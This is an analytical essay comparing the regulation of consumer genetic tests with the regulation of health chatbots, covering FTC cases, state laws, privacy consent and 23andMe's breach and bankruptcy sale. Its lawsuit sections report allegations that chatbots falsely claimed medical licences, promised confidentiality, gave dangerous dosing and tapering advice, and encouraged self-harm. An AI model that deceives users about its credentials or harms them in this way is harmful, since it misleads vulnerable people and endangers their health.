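GeneLink, a Florida company, and its former subsidiary foru International sold supplements and a skin serum supposedly matched to each customer's DNA. Each product cost more than $100 a month. In January 2014, the FTC announced a case alleging that the companies had promised to make up for customers' genetic disadvantages and had used testimonials to claim that the supplements could treat serious diseases. The GAO had exposed very similar products in 2006. James Evans, a geneticist who edited a leading journal in the field, dismissed the science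 behind such recommendations in Scientific American's *After 23andMe, Another Personal Genetics Firm Is Charged with False Advertising*.

CRI Genetics, based in California, sold DNA tests for $99 to $199, mainly to people curious about their ancestry. It also sold health and wellness reports. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed jointly with California, alleged that the company had exaggerated the accuracy of its ancestry reports and used several tricks to sell them.

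| | GeneLink and foru | CRI Genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Supplements matched to DNA treat diabetes, heart disease, arthritis and insomnia | Ancestry results are over 90% accurate, and better than rivals' |
| What was missing | Adequate studies showing that the supplements treat these diseases | Rivals' data and error rates, and any basis for one accuracy figure for all customers |
| Money paid | None announced | $700,000 to California |
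| Time from first sales to the case | Five to six years | Nearly seven years |

The GeneLink settlement was the FTC's first with sellers of personalised genomics products. Under the FTC's final orders of May 2014, the companies need at least two adequate and well-controlled studies before they can claim that a DNA-matched product treats or prevents a disease. If they claim it works for people with a particular variant, they need randomised trials in people who have that variant. This is evidence of clinical utility, which the FDA never required of 23andMe. The difference is reasonable, because GeneLink had promised to treat disease, while 23andMe's authorised reports only give information about risk.

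Maureen Ohlhausen, the one commissioner who voted against the settlement, thought that requiring two trials was excessive and could keep useful information from consumers. Chatbot companies could make the same objection with some justification. Requiring two randomised trials would be sensible for a claim that a chatbot treats depression, but not for a claim that it explains cholesterol results clearly.

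GeneLink sold its products through a network of independent sellers, and the settlement required the companies to monitor those sellers' claims as well as their own. The settlement also covered charges of lax data security.

The complaint against CRI shows how regulators can challenge an accuracy claim without running any tests. A company estimates ancestry by comparing a customer's DNA with a collection of DNA from people whose ancestry is known. Each company keeps its collection and error rates secret, so CRI could not have known that it was more accurate than its rivals. Accuracy also varies with the customer's ancestry, so CRI had no basis for promising everyone more than 90% accuracy.

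Some of the other allegations did not depend on genetics. CRI advertised a patented algorithm but had no patent. Its reviews came from a paid writer, and an actor played a satisfied customer named Wayne. It also secretly ran a review site, Genetics Digest, which rated CRI 4.9 out of 5 and placed it above 23andMe and AncestryDNA.

CRI settled without admitting the violations. It had to notify everyone who bought a test between January 2017 and May 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DNA Testing Provider Settles FTC and California Attorney General Deception Claims*. The FTC's order also bars it from misrepresenting any DNA test it sells.

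### What the FTC has done about chatbots

The FTC has investigated chatbots but apparently has not brought a case over a chatbot's medical advice. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* describes hearings, letters and investigations in 2025 by the FTC, the FDA, members of Congress and state attorneys general. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, particularly for harm to children. The orders gather information and don't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

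The closest completed case is against DoNotPay, which advertised its legal advice chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC could use the same argument against a company that advertises an "AI doctor", a term that *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes as common in marketing.

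### When a chatbot poses as a doctor

California already banned people and companies from falsely implying that they held a healthcare licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes those bans enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a forbidden title in its "advertising or functionality". It also forbids an AI system to imply that its advice comes from a licensed human. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

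Because this law applies to "functionality", a company can break it through its chatbot's answers, even without advertising anything. But the law regulates only who the advice seems to come from, so a chatbot that openly describes itself as software can recommend a dangerous dose without violating it.

California's licensing boards enforce the law and can seek injunctions. According to its *Legislative Advisory*, the California Board of Psychology may also have its investigators examine chatbots, and may send cease-and-desist letters, issue citations or begin formal discipline. The threat of an injunction will probably matter more than discipline to a technology company, which, unlike a psychologist, has no licence to lose.

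Pennsylvania is testing whether a state can police a chatbot's claims with an ordinary medical licensing law. It sued Character Technologies on 5 May 2026, according to *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026). A state investigator had searched the company's app, Character.AI, for "psychiatry" and found a character called Emilie, which had about 45,000 user interactions. When he wrote that he felt sad and tired, the chatbot suggested he might be depressed. It also said it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Pennsylvania can seek an injunction without proving that any patient was harmed.

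The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Emilie was created by a user. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer at Manatt, told Payne that the case raises the question of how closely a developer must police its users. The GeneLink order is a partial precedent because it required the companies to monitor claims by independent sellers. But those sellers were promoting products on GeneLink's behalf, while Emilie's creator may have had no connection with Character Technologies beyond using its app.

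Kentucky brought a broader case on 8 January 2026, when its attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders under consumer protection, privacy and other laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first of its kind brought by a state. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. The state also alleges that characters labelled as doctors and therapists gave minors mental health advice.

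In October Kentucky added allegations that characters had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). No court appears to have ruled on whether Kentucky's or Pennsylvania's allegations are true.

### When a chatbot does a doctor's job

Several people have sued OpenAI over advice from a chatbot that did not claim to be a person. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026) reported a lawsuit by David Rosenthal, from Washington state. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. No court appears to have ruled on his case yet.

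Other plaintiffs make similar allegations:

- The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that one of their claims uses California's new law on implied licences. That claim may fail if the advice came before the law took effect.
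- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a nervous system disorder and advised him to keep resting in a recliner. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) states that his doctors thought the immobility had probably caused the clots.

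These suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, or of something close to it. Whether software can practise medicine is unsettled. If it can, a chatbot that answers questions about a user's symptoms might be breaking the law even when it correctly tells them to go to hospital, because it can't hold a licence. If only people can practise medicine, a company could let software do work that would be a crime for an unlicensed person. A court might avoid both problems by treating the company as practising medicine through its software, but it would still have to decide where general information ends and medical practice begins.

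Federal law doesn't necessarily prevent states from acting. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Payne that a product can be a medical device and also be used to practise medicine, so neither the FDA nor a state can dismiss the problem as the other's job. Officials within a state can also disagree. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state's AI office to stop an experimental programme of automatic prescription renewals, arguing that each renewal needs a doctor's judgement, but the office refused.

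### What disclaimers and usage policies achieve

A disclaimer can correct a false impression only if users see it and believe it over the rest of the conversation. Character.AI's warning that everything is fiction has to compete with a character that supplies a licence number. The FTC has long held that fine print can't rescue a misleading advertisement, and a court could apply the same reasoning to a chat. (A disclaimer also affects whether the FDA considers a product a medical device.)

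Winters also alleges in his complaint that ChatGPT told him in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh, but that such warnings became rarer as he used it more. If that is right, a regulator that tests only the first answer will overestimate how often users see warnings in long conversations.

A usage policy is even weaker. Hooper Lundy's *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* describes an October 2025 policy that prohibits people from using OpenAI's products to provide medical advice. This might help OpenAI against a clinic that gave patients access to ChatGPT without a doctor. But the policy restricts how customers use the product, not the model's answers. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health ten weeks later.

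### The December 2025 order

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order doesn't itself block these laws, although Payne describes it as doing so. Its main practical effect is to create a Justice Department task force that can ask courts to strike down state laws. The order also threatens to withhold some federal funding.

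The order didn't stop Kentucky from suing four weeks later, or Pennsylvania from suing in May. Both relied on laws that apply to every business or to anyone claiming to be a doctor, which are harder to attack as AI regulation. California's law is easier to challenge because it names AI. But one of the order's main objections is to states making AI models change truthful answers, and California's ban on false medical credentials doesn't do that. The threat of a federal lawsuit may still discourage states from passing broader rules on what chatbots can tell patients.

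### When the company promises very little

GeneLink and CRI gave regulators advertisements to quote. OpenAI's advertising is more modest and offers much less to attack.

Some of the company's claims are still specific enough to check, such as its announcement that its free model had become better at recognising when users may need urgent care. The FTC could ask for the tests behind that statement and check whether they involved ordinary users, as the Oxford experiment did. A claim to be safer than rivals would also need evidence, but a chatbot company could get that evidence more easily than CRI could, because anyone can put the same questions to several chatbots.

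When a company promises little about its product, regulators have to examine the product's answers. False credentials are easy to prove, because an investigator can ask many chatbot characters whether they hold a medical licence, and any that say yes are wrong. Bad medical advice is harder to prove, because someone has to establish the right answer and decide how many mistakes are too many. The FTC could try to show that a chatbot is unfair rather than deceptive, but it would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, and nobody has good figures for either.

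The private lawsuits mostly target the design instead. Winters alleges that ChatGPT remembered his religious beliefs and used them to reassure him, and that OpenAI built it to keep him talking. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* lists a defective-design claim among Winters's allegations. A court could order a design change, such as repeating urgent warnings in long conversations, without judging every answer. But it would need evidence that the change makes users safer, since people may learn to ignore warnings that are repeated constantly.

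### How this compares with premarket review

Premarket review can protect people sooner than policing claims after sale, but only if the regulator insists on review from the start. 23andMe had sold health reports for about six years before the FDA stopped it, roughly as long as GeneLink had been collecting customers' DNA when the FTC acted.

The delay matters more for chatbots because a company can replace the model before a case ends. OpenAI responded to the Nelson family's suit by pointing out that the version Nelson used is no longer available. At the pace of the CRI case, a false claim first made in 2026 would lead to a settlement around 2033. Court procedure can add to the delay. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices law, but the case moved to federal court, and a judge did not send it back to state court until September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026,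 *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). An order against a chatbot company therefore needs to cover future models as well as the one in the complaint.

The genetic cases were also a weak deterrent. CRI's revenue from 2017 to 2021 was as much as $42.8 million, so its penalty may have been only about 1.6% of sales. If the false claims brought in 2% of that revenue, or about $860,000, CRI made more from them than it paid. GeneLink faced penalties only if it broke its promises again, at up to $16,000 per violation.

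State laws that count each violation separately could cost companies more. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a court found one violation for each of 5,000 children, the total would be $10 million, and ten violations per child would bring it to $100 million. Premarket review instead deters companies by preventing them from earning anything from a product if they can't prove their case.

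Neither approach reliably compensates people. CRI's penalty went to California, not to its customers, and the FDA doesn't pay anyone who relied on a bad test. Injured people usually have to sue and prove that the advice caused the harm. Winters must show that he would have moved around more or seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT. Google and Character.AI did settle a group of suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. But a company may be unable to pay. If Bot Mutiny is right that Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy, later plaintiffs may recover little.

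Strict premarket review can even make compensation harder to get. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims by people injured by a device. Easier routes such as 510(k) clearance generally leave patients more room to sue. If Congress required full approval for health chatbots, it would need to decide whether users like Rosenthal and Winters should keep their right to sue.

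## What did customers consent to?

Someone who buys a consumer genetic test agrees to receive health information that may be wrong or distressing, and to let a company use their data. The FDA made companies take consent to receiving the information seriously, at least for the most frightening results. Consent to data use was weaker, because few customers read the terms and nobody could list every future use. Health chatbots have both problems, and a single agreement at sign-up is even less adequate for them.

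### Agreeing to hear bad news

Before a genetic test in a clinic, a doctor or genetic counsellor normally discusses with the patient what the test is for, what it might find and what a result could mean for relatives. Sequencing makes this conversation harder because it can produce information about thousands of traits and diseases, and doctors may interpret the same finding differently in a few years. *Readability of informed consent forms for whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* notes that professional recommendations often treat counselling before the test as crucial.

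Consumer companies mostly replaced the consent conversation with web pages. 23andMe's *Terms of Service* (2023) warned customers that once they had their genetic information, "the knowledge is irrevocable", and that they might learn that their father was not their genetic father. It advised very anxious customers to speak to a doctor or counsellor before giving a sample. This is good advice, but it appeared in a long contract that also covered refunds and arbitration.

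The FDA required something better for the worst results. Under FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017), a company needs a separate opt-in page for each life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease that people can do little or nothing to prevent, treat or cure. The page must:

- let the customer accept or decline that particular result
- explain the risk if the customer turns out to have the variant
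- give any professional guidelines on when to test for the disease
- recommend talking to a professional before seeing the result.

The FDA had never required such a page before, according to Inside Health Policy. 23andMe told a British parliamentary committee in 2020 that it kept its reports on diseases like Alzheimer's hidden unless the customer chose to see them. This is the right default because customers can still change their mind after declining, but not after reading the report.

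A chatbot company can't write an opt-in page for every disease, but its chatbot can ask whether someone wants distressing information before giving it. For example, someone newly diagnosed with motor neurone disease may ask what the condition is without wanting to know how long patients usually live. The chatbot could explain the disease first, then ask whether they want to hear about survival. It shouldn't ask permission before telling someone to go to hospital. The FDA limited its opt-in pages to diseases with few or no options, and the same limit would work here.

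### 23andMe's layers of consent

23andMe divided consent to data use into separate choices. Its *Research Participation and Consent* describes one choice about taking part in research and another about sharing individual records with outside researchers. Its *Full Privacy Statement*, updated in May 2026, also describes a choice about storing the saliva sample.

| Layer | What the customer agrees to | How the customer can refuse or withdraw |
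|---|---|---|
| Terms of service (2023 version) | The company analyses the sample and owes the customer nothing for products it develops from the data | By not using the service |
| Privacy statement | Other uses, such as improving the company's products | Refusing research does not rule these out |
| Research consent | Company researchers study the customer's DNA, survey answers and use of the website, without their name | At any time, but only for studies that start more than 30 days later |
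| Individual data sharing | Approved outside researchers receive the customer's own record, without their name | Separately, while staying in the company's research |
| Sample storage | The company keeps the saliva and may analyse it again | By choosing to discard it, which is irreversible |

23andMe's *Research Consent Document* is very broad. It covers open-ended work on diseases, traits and human history, some of it with drug companies such as GSK. A customer who agreed in 2015 could not have known that the company would use their DNA to study COVID-19 in 2020, though most customers would probably have approved. They might have been more surprised that the company could sequence their whole genome from a stored sample, or study the bacteria in their saliva, when they had paid for a chip-based test that reads a small fraction of their DNA.

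When it had sold 10 million kits, 23andMe (2019) reported that about 80% of its customers had consented to research. In Britain, the share was about 82% in May 2020, and 86% among people who had joined that year.

The Hastings Center's *Read the Fine Print Before Sending Your Spit to 23andMe* criticises online consent for bundling a service, medical information and research. That seems a little harsh about the research, since about one customer in five refused to take part and still got their reports. But customers who clicked yes had agreed to help research in general, and had not necessarily thought about which studies or drug companies they would be helping.

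### Most companies did worse

In 2018 James Hazel and Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt University examined the policies of 90 genetic testing companies operating in the United States. More than 40% had no readily accessible policy or had one that covered use of their website but not the customer's DNA, according to Popular Science's *The Opt Out*. The Regulatory Review's *Once They Are Tested, Can Genes Stay Private?* (2019) reports that about half the policies promised not to share data with third parties, while the others allowed sharing or didn't mention it. The vast majority of companies had no policy on whether they would tell customers about a security breach.

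The survey gave a tiny company the same weight as 23andMe, so it doesn't show what the typical customer agreed to. But Hazel and Slobogin found that even the comprehensive policies lacked specific details and clear language.

Many customers would have struggled with the text in any case. *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Data Privacy* reports that companies sometimes write these agreements at a college reading level. Plainer writing would help only the customers who read the agreements, and there may not be many of them. A genetic counsellor writing for SoundRocket cites a 2018 experiment in which 98% of students who signed up for an invented social network agreed to hand over their first-born child. People who send their DNA to a laboratory have more at stake than those students did, but they click through the same kind of page.

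Most of the policies that allowed sharing promised to remove the customer's name first. This protects people less than it seems to, because DNA is itself an identifier. Suppose two letters are equally common at a given position in the genome. A person then has a 25% chance of two copies of the first letter, 50% of one of each and 25% of two copies of the second. The chance that two unrelated people match at that position is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25², or 37.5%. The chance that they match at all of 30 such independent positions is 0.375³⁰, about 1 in 6 trillion. A 23andMe chip reads hundreds of thousands of positions.

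Identifying an unnamed record would still require other information, such as a named DNA record. The researchers who first showed that this was possible reportedly called the risk "phenomenally low". The risk grows as more people add named DNA records to databases.

### Relatives never agreed

Matranga (2020) notes that a test can also disclose information about a customer's relatives, who may share up to half of the customer's genetic makeup. If a woman's test correctly finds a harmful BRCA variant that she inherited from a parent, each of her brothers and sisters has about a 1 in 2 chance of having it too. Anyone who sees her result learns this about her siblings, even if they never bought a test. 23andMe acknowledges in its research consent that a breach could expose information about family members.

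Asking relatives for permission would not work well. A woman with two living parents, three siblings and two children would need seven signatures, and any one of them could stop her learning about her own health. Matranga would instead bring testing companies under the health privacy law HIPAA and ban public disclosure of genetic information, even when it is supposedly anonymous. This would protect relatives without asking them. But if the ban applied to customers too, it would have stopped 21 people from posting the files that helped Weedon and colleagues show how often raw data is wrong.

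### Changing the terms afterwards

Even customers who read the terms can find that the company has since changed them. *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, an FTC complaint, describes how this happened at 1Health, formerly Vitagene, a California company that sold DNA-based health reports and supplements.

From at least 2017 until April 2020, 1Health's policy allowed it to share customers' personal information only in narrow circumstances, such as with a testing laboratory or the customer's doctor. In 2020 the company published new policies that allowed sharing with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others. The new policies also applied to people who had bought their tests under the old policy. 1Health posted the new policies online but did not contact those customers or ask for their consent.

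1Health had reserved the right to change its policy, and its old terms treated any further use of the service as agreement. The FTC still considered the change unfair. It acted even though 1Health had not yet started sharing DNA data more widely, such as with supermarkets, because the company could have begun at any time without telling anyone.

1Health had also made it hard for customers to withdraw consent. It promised that they could delete their data from all its servers, but it left health reports on at least 2,383 people in publicly accessible online storage. It had no inventory of what was stored there, so until July 2019 it couldn't search those files when someone asked for deletion. It also promised to destroy saliva samples after analysis, but its contract with the laboratory didn't require this.

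Under the settlement, which the FTC announced in June 2023, 1Health must get customers' express consent before it shares their health data with third parties, whether it collected the data before or after the 2020 change. It also had to tell its laboratories to destroy samples they had kept for more than 180 days. The company paid $75,000. The FTC (2024) later sent refunds to more than 2,400 people, an average of at most about $31 each.

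The 1Health settlement matters more for its principle than for the money. The FTC holds that a company can't unilaterally apply an important privacy change to data it already has. Because 1Health settled, no court tested that position. Under 23andMe's November 2023 terms, issued two months after the FTC finalised the order, continued use still counted as acceptance of any changes.

### California's answer

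More than a dozen states now have genetic privacy laws. California's, set out in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 41* (2021), requires a consumer testing company to get separate express consent for:

- the basic use of the customer's genetic data, including who can see it
- storing the sample once the test is done
- each use beyond the main purpose of the test
- each transfer to a third party, which the company must name
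- marketing based on the customer's genetic data.

The company can't infer consent from inaction or get it through "dark patterns", meaning screens designed to manipulate people's choices. It can't charge customers more or give them worse service for refusing. If a customer withdraws consent, the company must act on the withdrawal and destroy any stored sample within 30 days. Virginia's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets the same time limit for both.

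A company that breaks California's law faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per negligent violation and up to $10,000 per wilful one. The money goes to the person whose data was involved. But only public prosecutors can bring a case, so a customer may get nothing if the local prosecutor is too busy to bring one.

The law's main gap is de-identified data, which doesn't count as genetic data and so is exempt from the consent rules. Lawmakers defined it strictly, as data that no one can link to a particular person, and noted in the same law that 30 to 80 DNA positions could be enough to identify someone. Read literally, the exemption might cover pooled statistics but hardly ever an individual's DNA record, though companies have an obvious reason to interpret it more broadly.

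### What chatbot companies promise

Chatbot companies have made stronger promises about medical records that users connect than about ordinary conversations. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford studied the privacy policies of six large AI developers and found that all six appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default.

| Product | Training | Keeping and deleting |
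|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Connected medical records: no (2026). Ordinary conversations: yes, unless the user opts out (2025) | OpenAI deletes synced records within 30 days of disconnection, but details already in a conversation stay until the user deletes it (2026) |
| Claude | Connected health data: no (January 2026). Ordinary conversations: the user chooses (since autumn 2025) | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days (2025) |
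| Gemini | Ordinary conversations: yes, unless the user opts out (2025) | Up to three years for conversations that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them (2025) |

Users can't easily tell a health conversation from an ordinary one. At the January launch, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT's separate health space, according to Epstein Becker Green. But the testers mostly asked their health questions outside that space, where ordinary settings applied. The space no longer exists, and OpenAI's promise about connected records doesn't by itself cover a symptom that someone types in.

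Some companies promise much less. In June 2025, *A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) described how Elon Musk had invited users of X to submit their X-rays and MRI scans to its chatbot, Grok. X's policy allowed it to share personal information with unnamed third parties, and X could change the policy at any time.

A chatbot can also contradict its company's policy. Geoghegan and Winters cite reports that chatbots on Instagram and Character.AI had claimed to be licensed therapists and promised confidentiality. A user who believes that has not agreed to what the company does with the conversation. Regulators could easily check for this by asking each chatbot who can read the conversation and comparing the answer with the written policy.

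Anthropic's 2025 change of terms shows how the 1Health principle applies to a chatbot. The company had not previously trained on most consumer conversations. When it decided to start, it asked existing users whether to allow it and applied the change only to new conversations and old ones that users resumed. But the switch that allowed training was already on when the request appeared. A genetic testing company that did this in California would have trouble showing that a customer who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch had given express consent.

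### Why a conversation is harder to consent to

A 23andMe customer decides once whether to share genetic data, before posting a tube of saliva. A chatbot user may begin with recipes, mention a medicine a month later and ask about a miscarriage a year after that. When they accepted the terms, they did not know they would share any of this. The company could ask for consent again whenever a conversation turns to health, but people who see the same request every week will soon stop reading it. It would be better to ask when something significant changes, such as the first time a user uploads a medical record.

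Chatbot users also share information about other people. A genetic test gives a probability about a blood relative, but a chatbot user can type in a mother's dementia diagnosis or a colleague's drinking problem, with names. Someone who cares for a sick parent can hardly avoid this. The company can't ask the parent for permission and probably doesn't know who the parent is.

Deletion is an even bigger problem. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers slightly in response to huge amounts of text, so the model holds no separate record of one conversation that could be removed. Deleting the stored copy keeps the conversation out of future training but doesn't undo past training. The sure way to remove the conversation's influence is to retrain the model without it, which a company is unlikely to do for one user. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models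 it had built from users' photos without proper consent, but those models were much smaller than the ones behind AI chatbots.

Similarly, 23andMe customers can't withdraw their data from a study that has already used it. But a published study normally contains only summaries of the data, whereas language models can occasionally reproduce pieces of their training text. A company could reduce the problem by waiting, say, 60 days before training on any conversation, so that users have time to delete something they regret.

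Courts can also override a promise to delete. In 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order lasted several months and covered people who had nothing to do with the case.

### Which rules carry over

Most of California's rules would work for chatbots, but some protect less than they do in genetic testing.

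| Rule for genetic data | Chatbot version | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for each extra use | A separate choice about training, switched off at first | What people will later do with the trained model |
| Consent for each named recipient | The same | Court orders and breaches |
| Withdrawal within 30 days | No new training, and deletion of stored conversations | Models already trained |
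| Destruction of the sample | Deletion of uploaded scans and records | Details copied into a conversation, unless the company deletes those too |
| No penalty for refusing | The same answers at the same price | Very little |

About 80% of 23andMe's customers actively agreed to research, which suggests that many users would switch training on, though companies may object that few would. The share would probably be lower than 23andMe's, because people may be less willing to help improve a product than to help find a cure for Parkinson's disease. A company that thinks training on health conversations will make its advice safer can explain that to users and ask for their consent.

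*Privacy aspects of direct-to-consumer artificial intelligence/machine learning health apps* (Gerke and Rezaeikhonakdar, 2022) called for more effort to educate consumers and a federal privacy law similar to Europe's. Education would help people find the setting that controls whether their data is used for training, but it can't help them foresee uses the company hasn't thought of yet.

Lawmakers can ban the most harmful uses of data even if customers have consented to them. One provision of California's genetic privacy law forbids testing companies, with narrow exceptions, to give a customer's genetic data to health or life insurers or to employers, even if the customer has clicked "I agree". A similar ban for health conversations with AI would protect people who never read the terms. It could also protect people whom a user describes, such as a mother or colleague, who never had the chance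 to refuse.

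## What happened to the data afterwards?

Few customers can have expected what happened to their genetic data after they sent in their saliva. A drug company used it for research, police searched genealogy databases for suspects' relatives, hackers stole information about nearly 7 million people from 23andMe, and 23andMe sold its whole database in bankruptcy in 2025. Federal privacy law did little to control any of this, and it does little more to protect health conversations with a chatbot.

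### Drug research

On 25 July 2018, 23andMe announced that the drug company GSK would invest $300 million in it and use data from consenting customers to look for new medicines. If people with a variant that weakens a certain gene get a disease less often than other people, a drug that blocks the protein made by that gene might treat the disease. Finding such patterns takes DNA and health information from many people, and 23andMe had more than 5 million customers at the time of the announcement. The two companies began their first clinical trial, of a cancer drug, in 2020. GSK paid another $50 million in 2022 to extend the partnership until July 2023.

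About 80% of customers had opted in to research, so customers had agreed to this more clearly than to anything else that happened to their data, but the company received the money and they did not.

### Police searches

In April 2018 California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo for the Golden State Killer murders of the 1970s and 1980s. They had DNA from a crime scene, but it matched nobody in the criminal databases. Investigators uploaded a profile to GEDmatch, a free website where people post raw data files from companies like 23andMe to find relatives. They found distant cousins of the killer. Genealogists traced the cousins' family trees back to shared ancestors, then forward to men of the right age who had lived in the right places. Police confirmed the match with DNA that DeAngelo had left on a car door handle and a tissue.

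DeAngelo hadn't put his own DNA on the site. The geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* that year that a database of 1.28 million people would contain a third cousin or closer for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

GEDmatch made police searches opt-in in May 2019. By November only about 185,000 of its 1.3 million users had opted in, but a Florida judge had given a detective a warrant to search the data of all users. The US Justice Department issued limits in 2019 that allow searches only on sites that tell users police may search their data. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the FBI had gone beyond those limits while investigating the murders of four Idaho students. The judge in that case refused to exclude the evidence.

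23andMe didn't let police search its database, and reported that it had never given them a customer's data without consent. But customers could download their raw data and post it on GEDmatch, where 23andMe's policy didn't apply.

### The 2023 breach

The fullest account of the breach comes from the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), whose allegations never went to trial. An attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites, including the genealogy site MyHeritage, on 23andMe and got into about 14,000 accounts. The attacker then exploited a coding error in DNA Relatives, a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives, to take information on nearly 7 million people. That is roughly 490 people for each account opened, so the attacker took most victims' information without using their passwords.

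The complaint alleges that the company missed clear warnings. On 6 July 2023 the company recorded more than a million successful logins to one account, when the whole site averaged about 151,000 logins a day. In August someone advertised customer data for sale, but the security team soon closed its investigation. In October a seller offered data on about 1.1 million people, described as being of Asian-Pacific Islander and Ashkenazi Jewish descent. The company privately paid the attacker a ransom. It also publicly blamed customers for reusing passwords.

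The attorneys general who investigated 23andMe found that it had failed to take ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or checking passwords against lists of stolen ones (Maryland Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*, 2026).

| Who receives the money | Amount | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
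| US customers who claimed by 17 February 2026 | $46.75 million | Court approved it in July 2026 |
| 42 attorneys general | $18 million | Announced in July 2026 |
| California | $6.01 million | Announced in October 2026, subject to court approval |
| UK government | £2.31 million | Fine imposed in June 2025 |

Maxwell (2026) calculated in *23andMe to Pay $70 Million In Victim and State Settlements* that the American settlements come to about $70 million. Particle News reported that the British fine concerned more than 155,000 UK customers.

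These sums are small compared with what the law allowed. California can seek up to $1,000 for each negligent violation of its genetic privacy law, and the breach affected nearly a million Californians. At one violation per person, the maximum penalty would have been almost $1 billion, but the state settled for about $6 per person. The Maryland Attorney General's Office attributed the size of the multistate settlement to the bankrupt company's limited funds and its many other creditors. Large penalties deter a company less if it has run out of money by the time they are imposed.

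### How customer data became an asset for sale

Legal claims over the breach were perhaps the biggest strain on 23andMe's finances, according to the June 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* in which Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale. When the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, its property became part of an estate that it had to manage for the benefit of its creditors. That property included customer data, which bankrupt companies regularly sell, as Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* points out.

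The sale went through several steps:

1. The company relied on its privacy statement. Since 2007 every version had allowed it to include personal information in a sale of its assets, and in 2022 it added the word "bankruptcy".
2. The parties agreed to a consumer privacy ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Congress created this role in 2005, mainly for sales that would break a company's own privacy policy.
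3. An auction opened on 14 May at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won it with $256 million.
4. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then offered $305 million through a new nonprofit, TTAM Research Institute. Regeneron didn't raise its bid.
5. 23andMe would move its business and data into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM.

The price came to about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers, though it covered the testing business as well as the data. Much of the money would go to people whose data the company had failed to protect.

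### What the states and the ombudsman argued

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia at first objected to the sale. Most settled or dropped their objections, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Their genetic privacy laws require separate express consent before a testing company transfers someone's genetic data, and 23andMe had not asked for it.

The company replied that bankruptcy law overrode those state laws as long as its privacy policy allowed the sale. Walsh rejected this argument, which no court seemed to have ruled on before. He reasoned that if the company were right, a bankrupt business could ignore a state ban on selling customer information to convicted identity thieves. This part of the ruling should help states in future cases.

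But Walsh also decided that the state laws didn't prevent this sale. He held that a wholly owned subsidiary wasn't a separate "person" or "third party" for this purpose, since otherwise a company might need every customer's consent to reorganise itself. The laws didn't restrict who could then buy the subsidiary. The states objected that this was a way around the consent rule, because TTAM would end up with the data either way.

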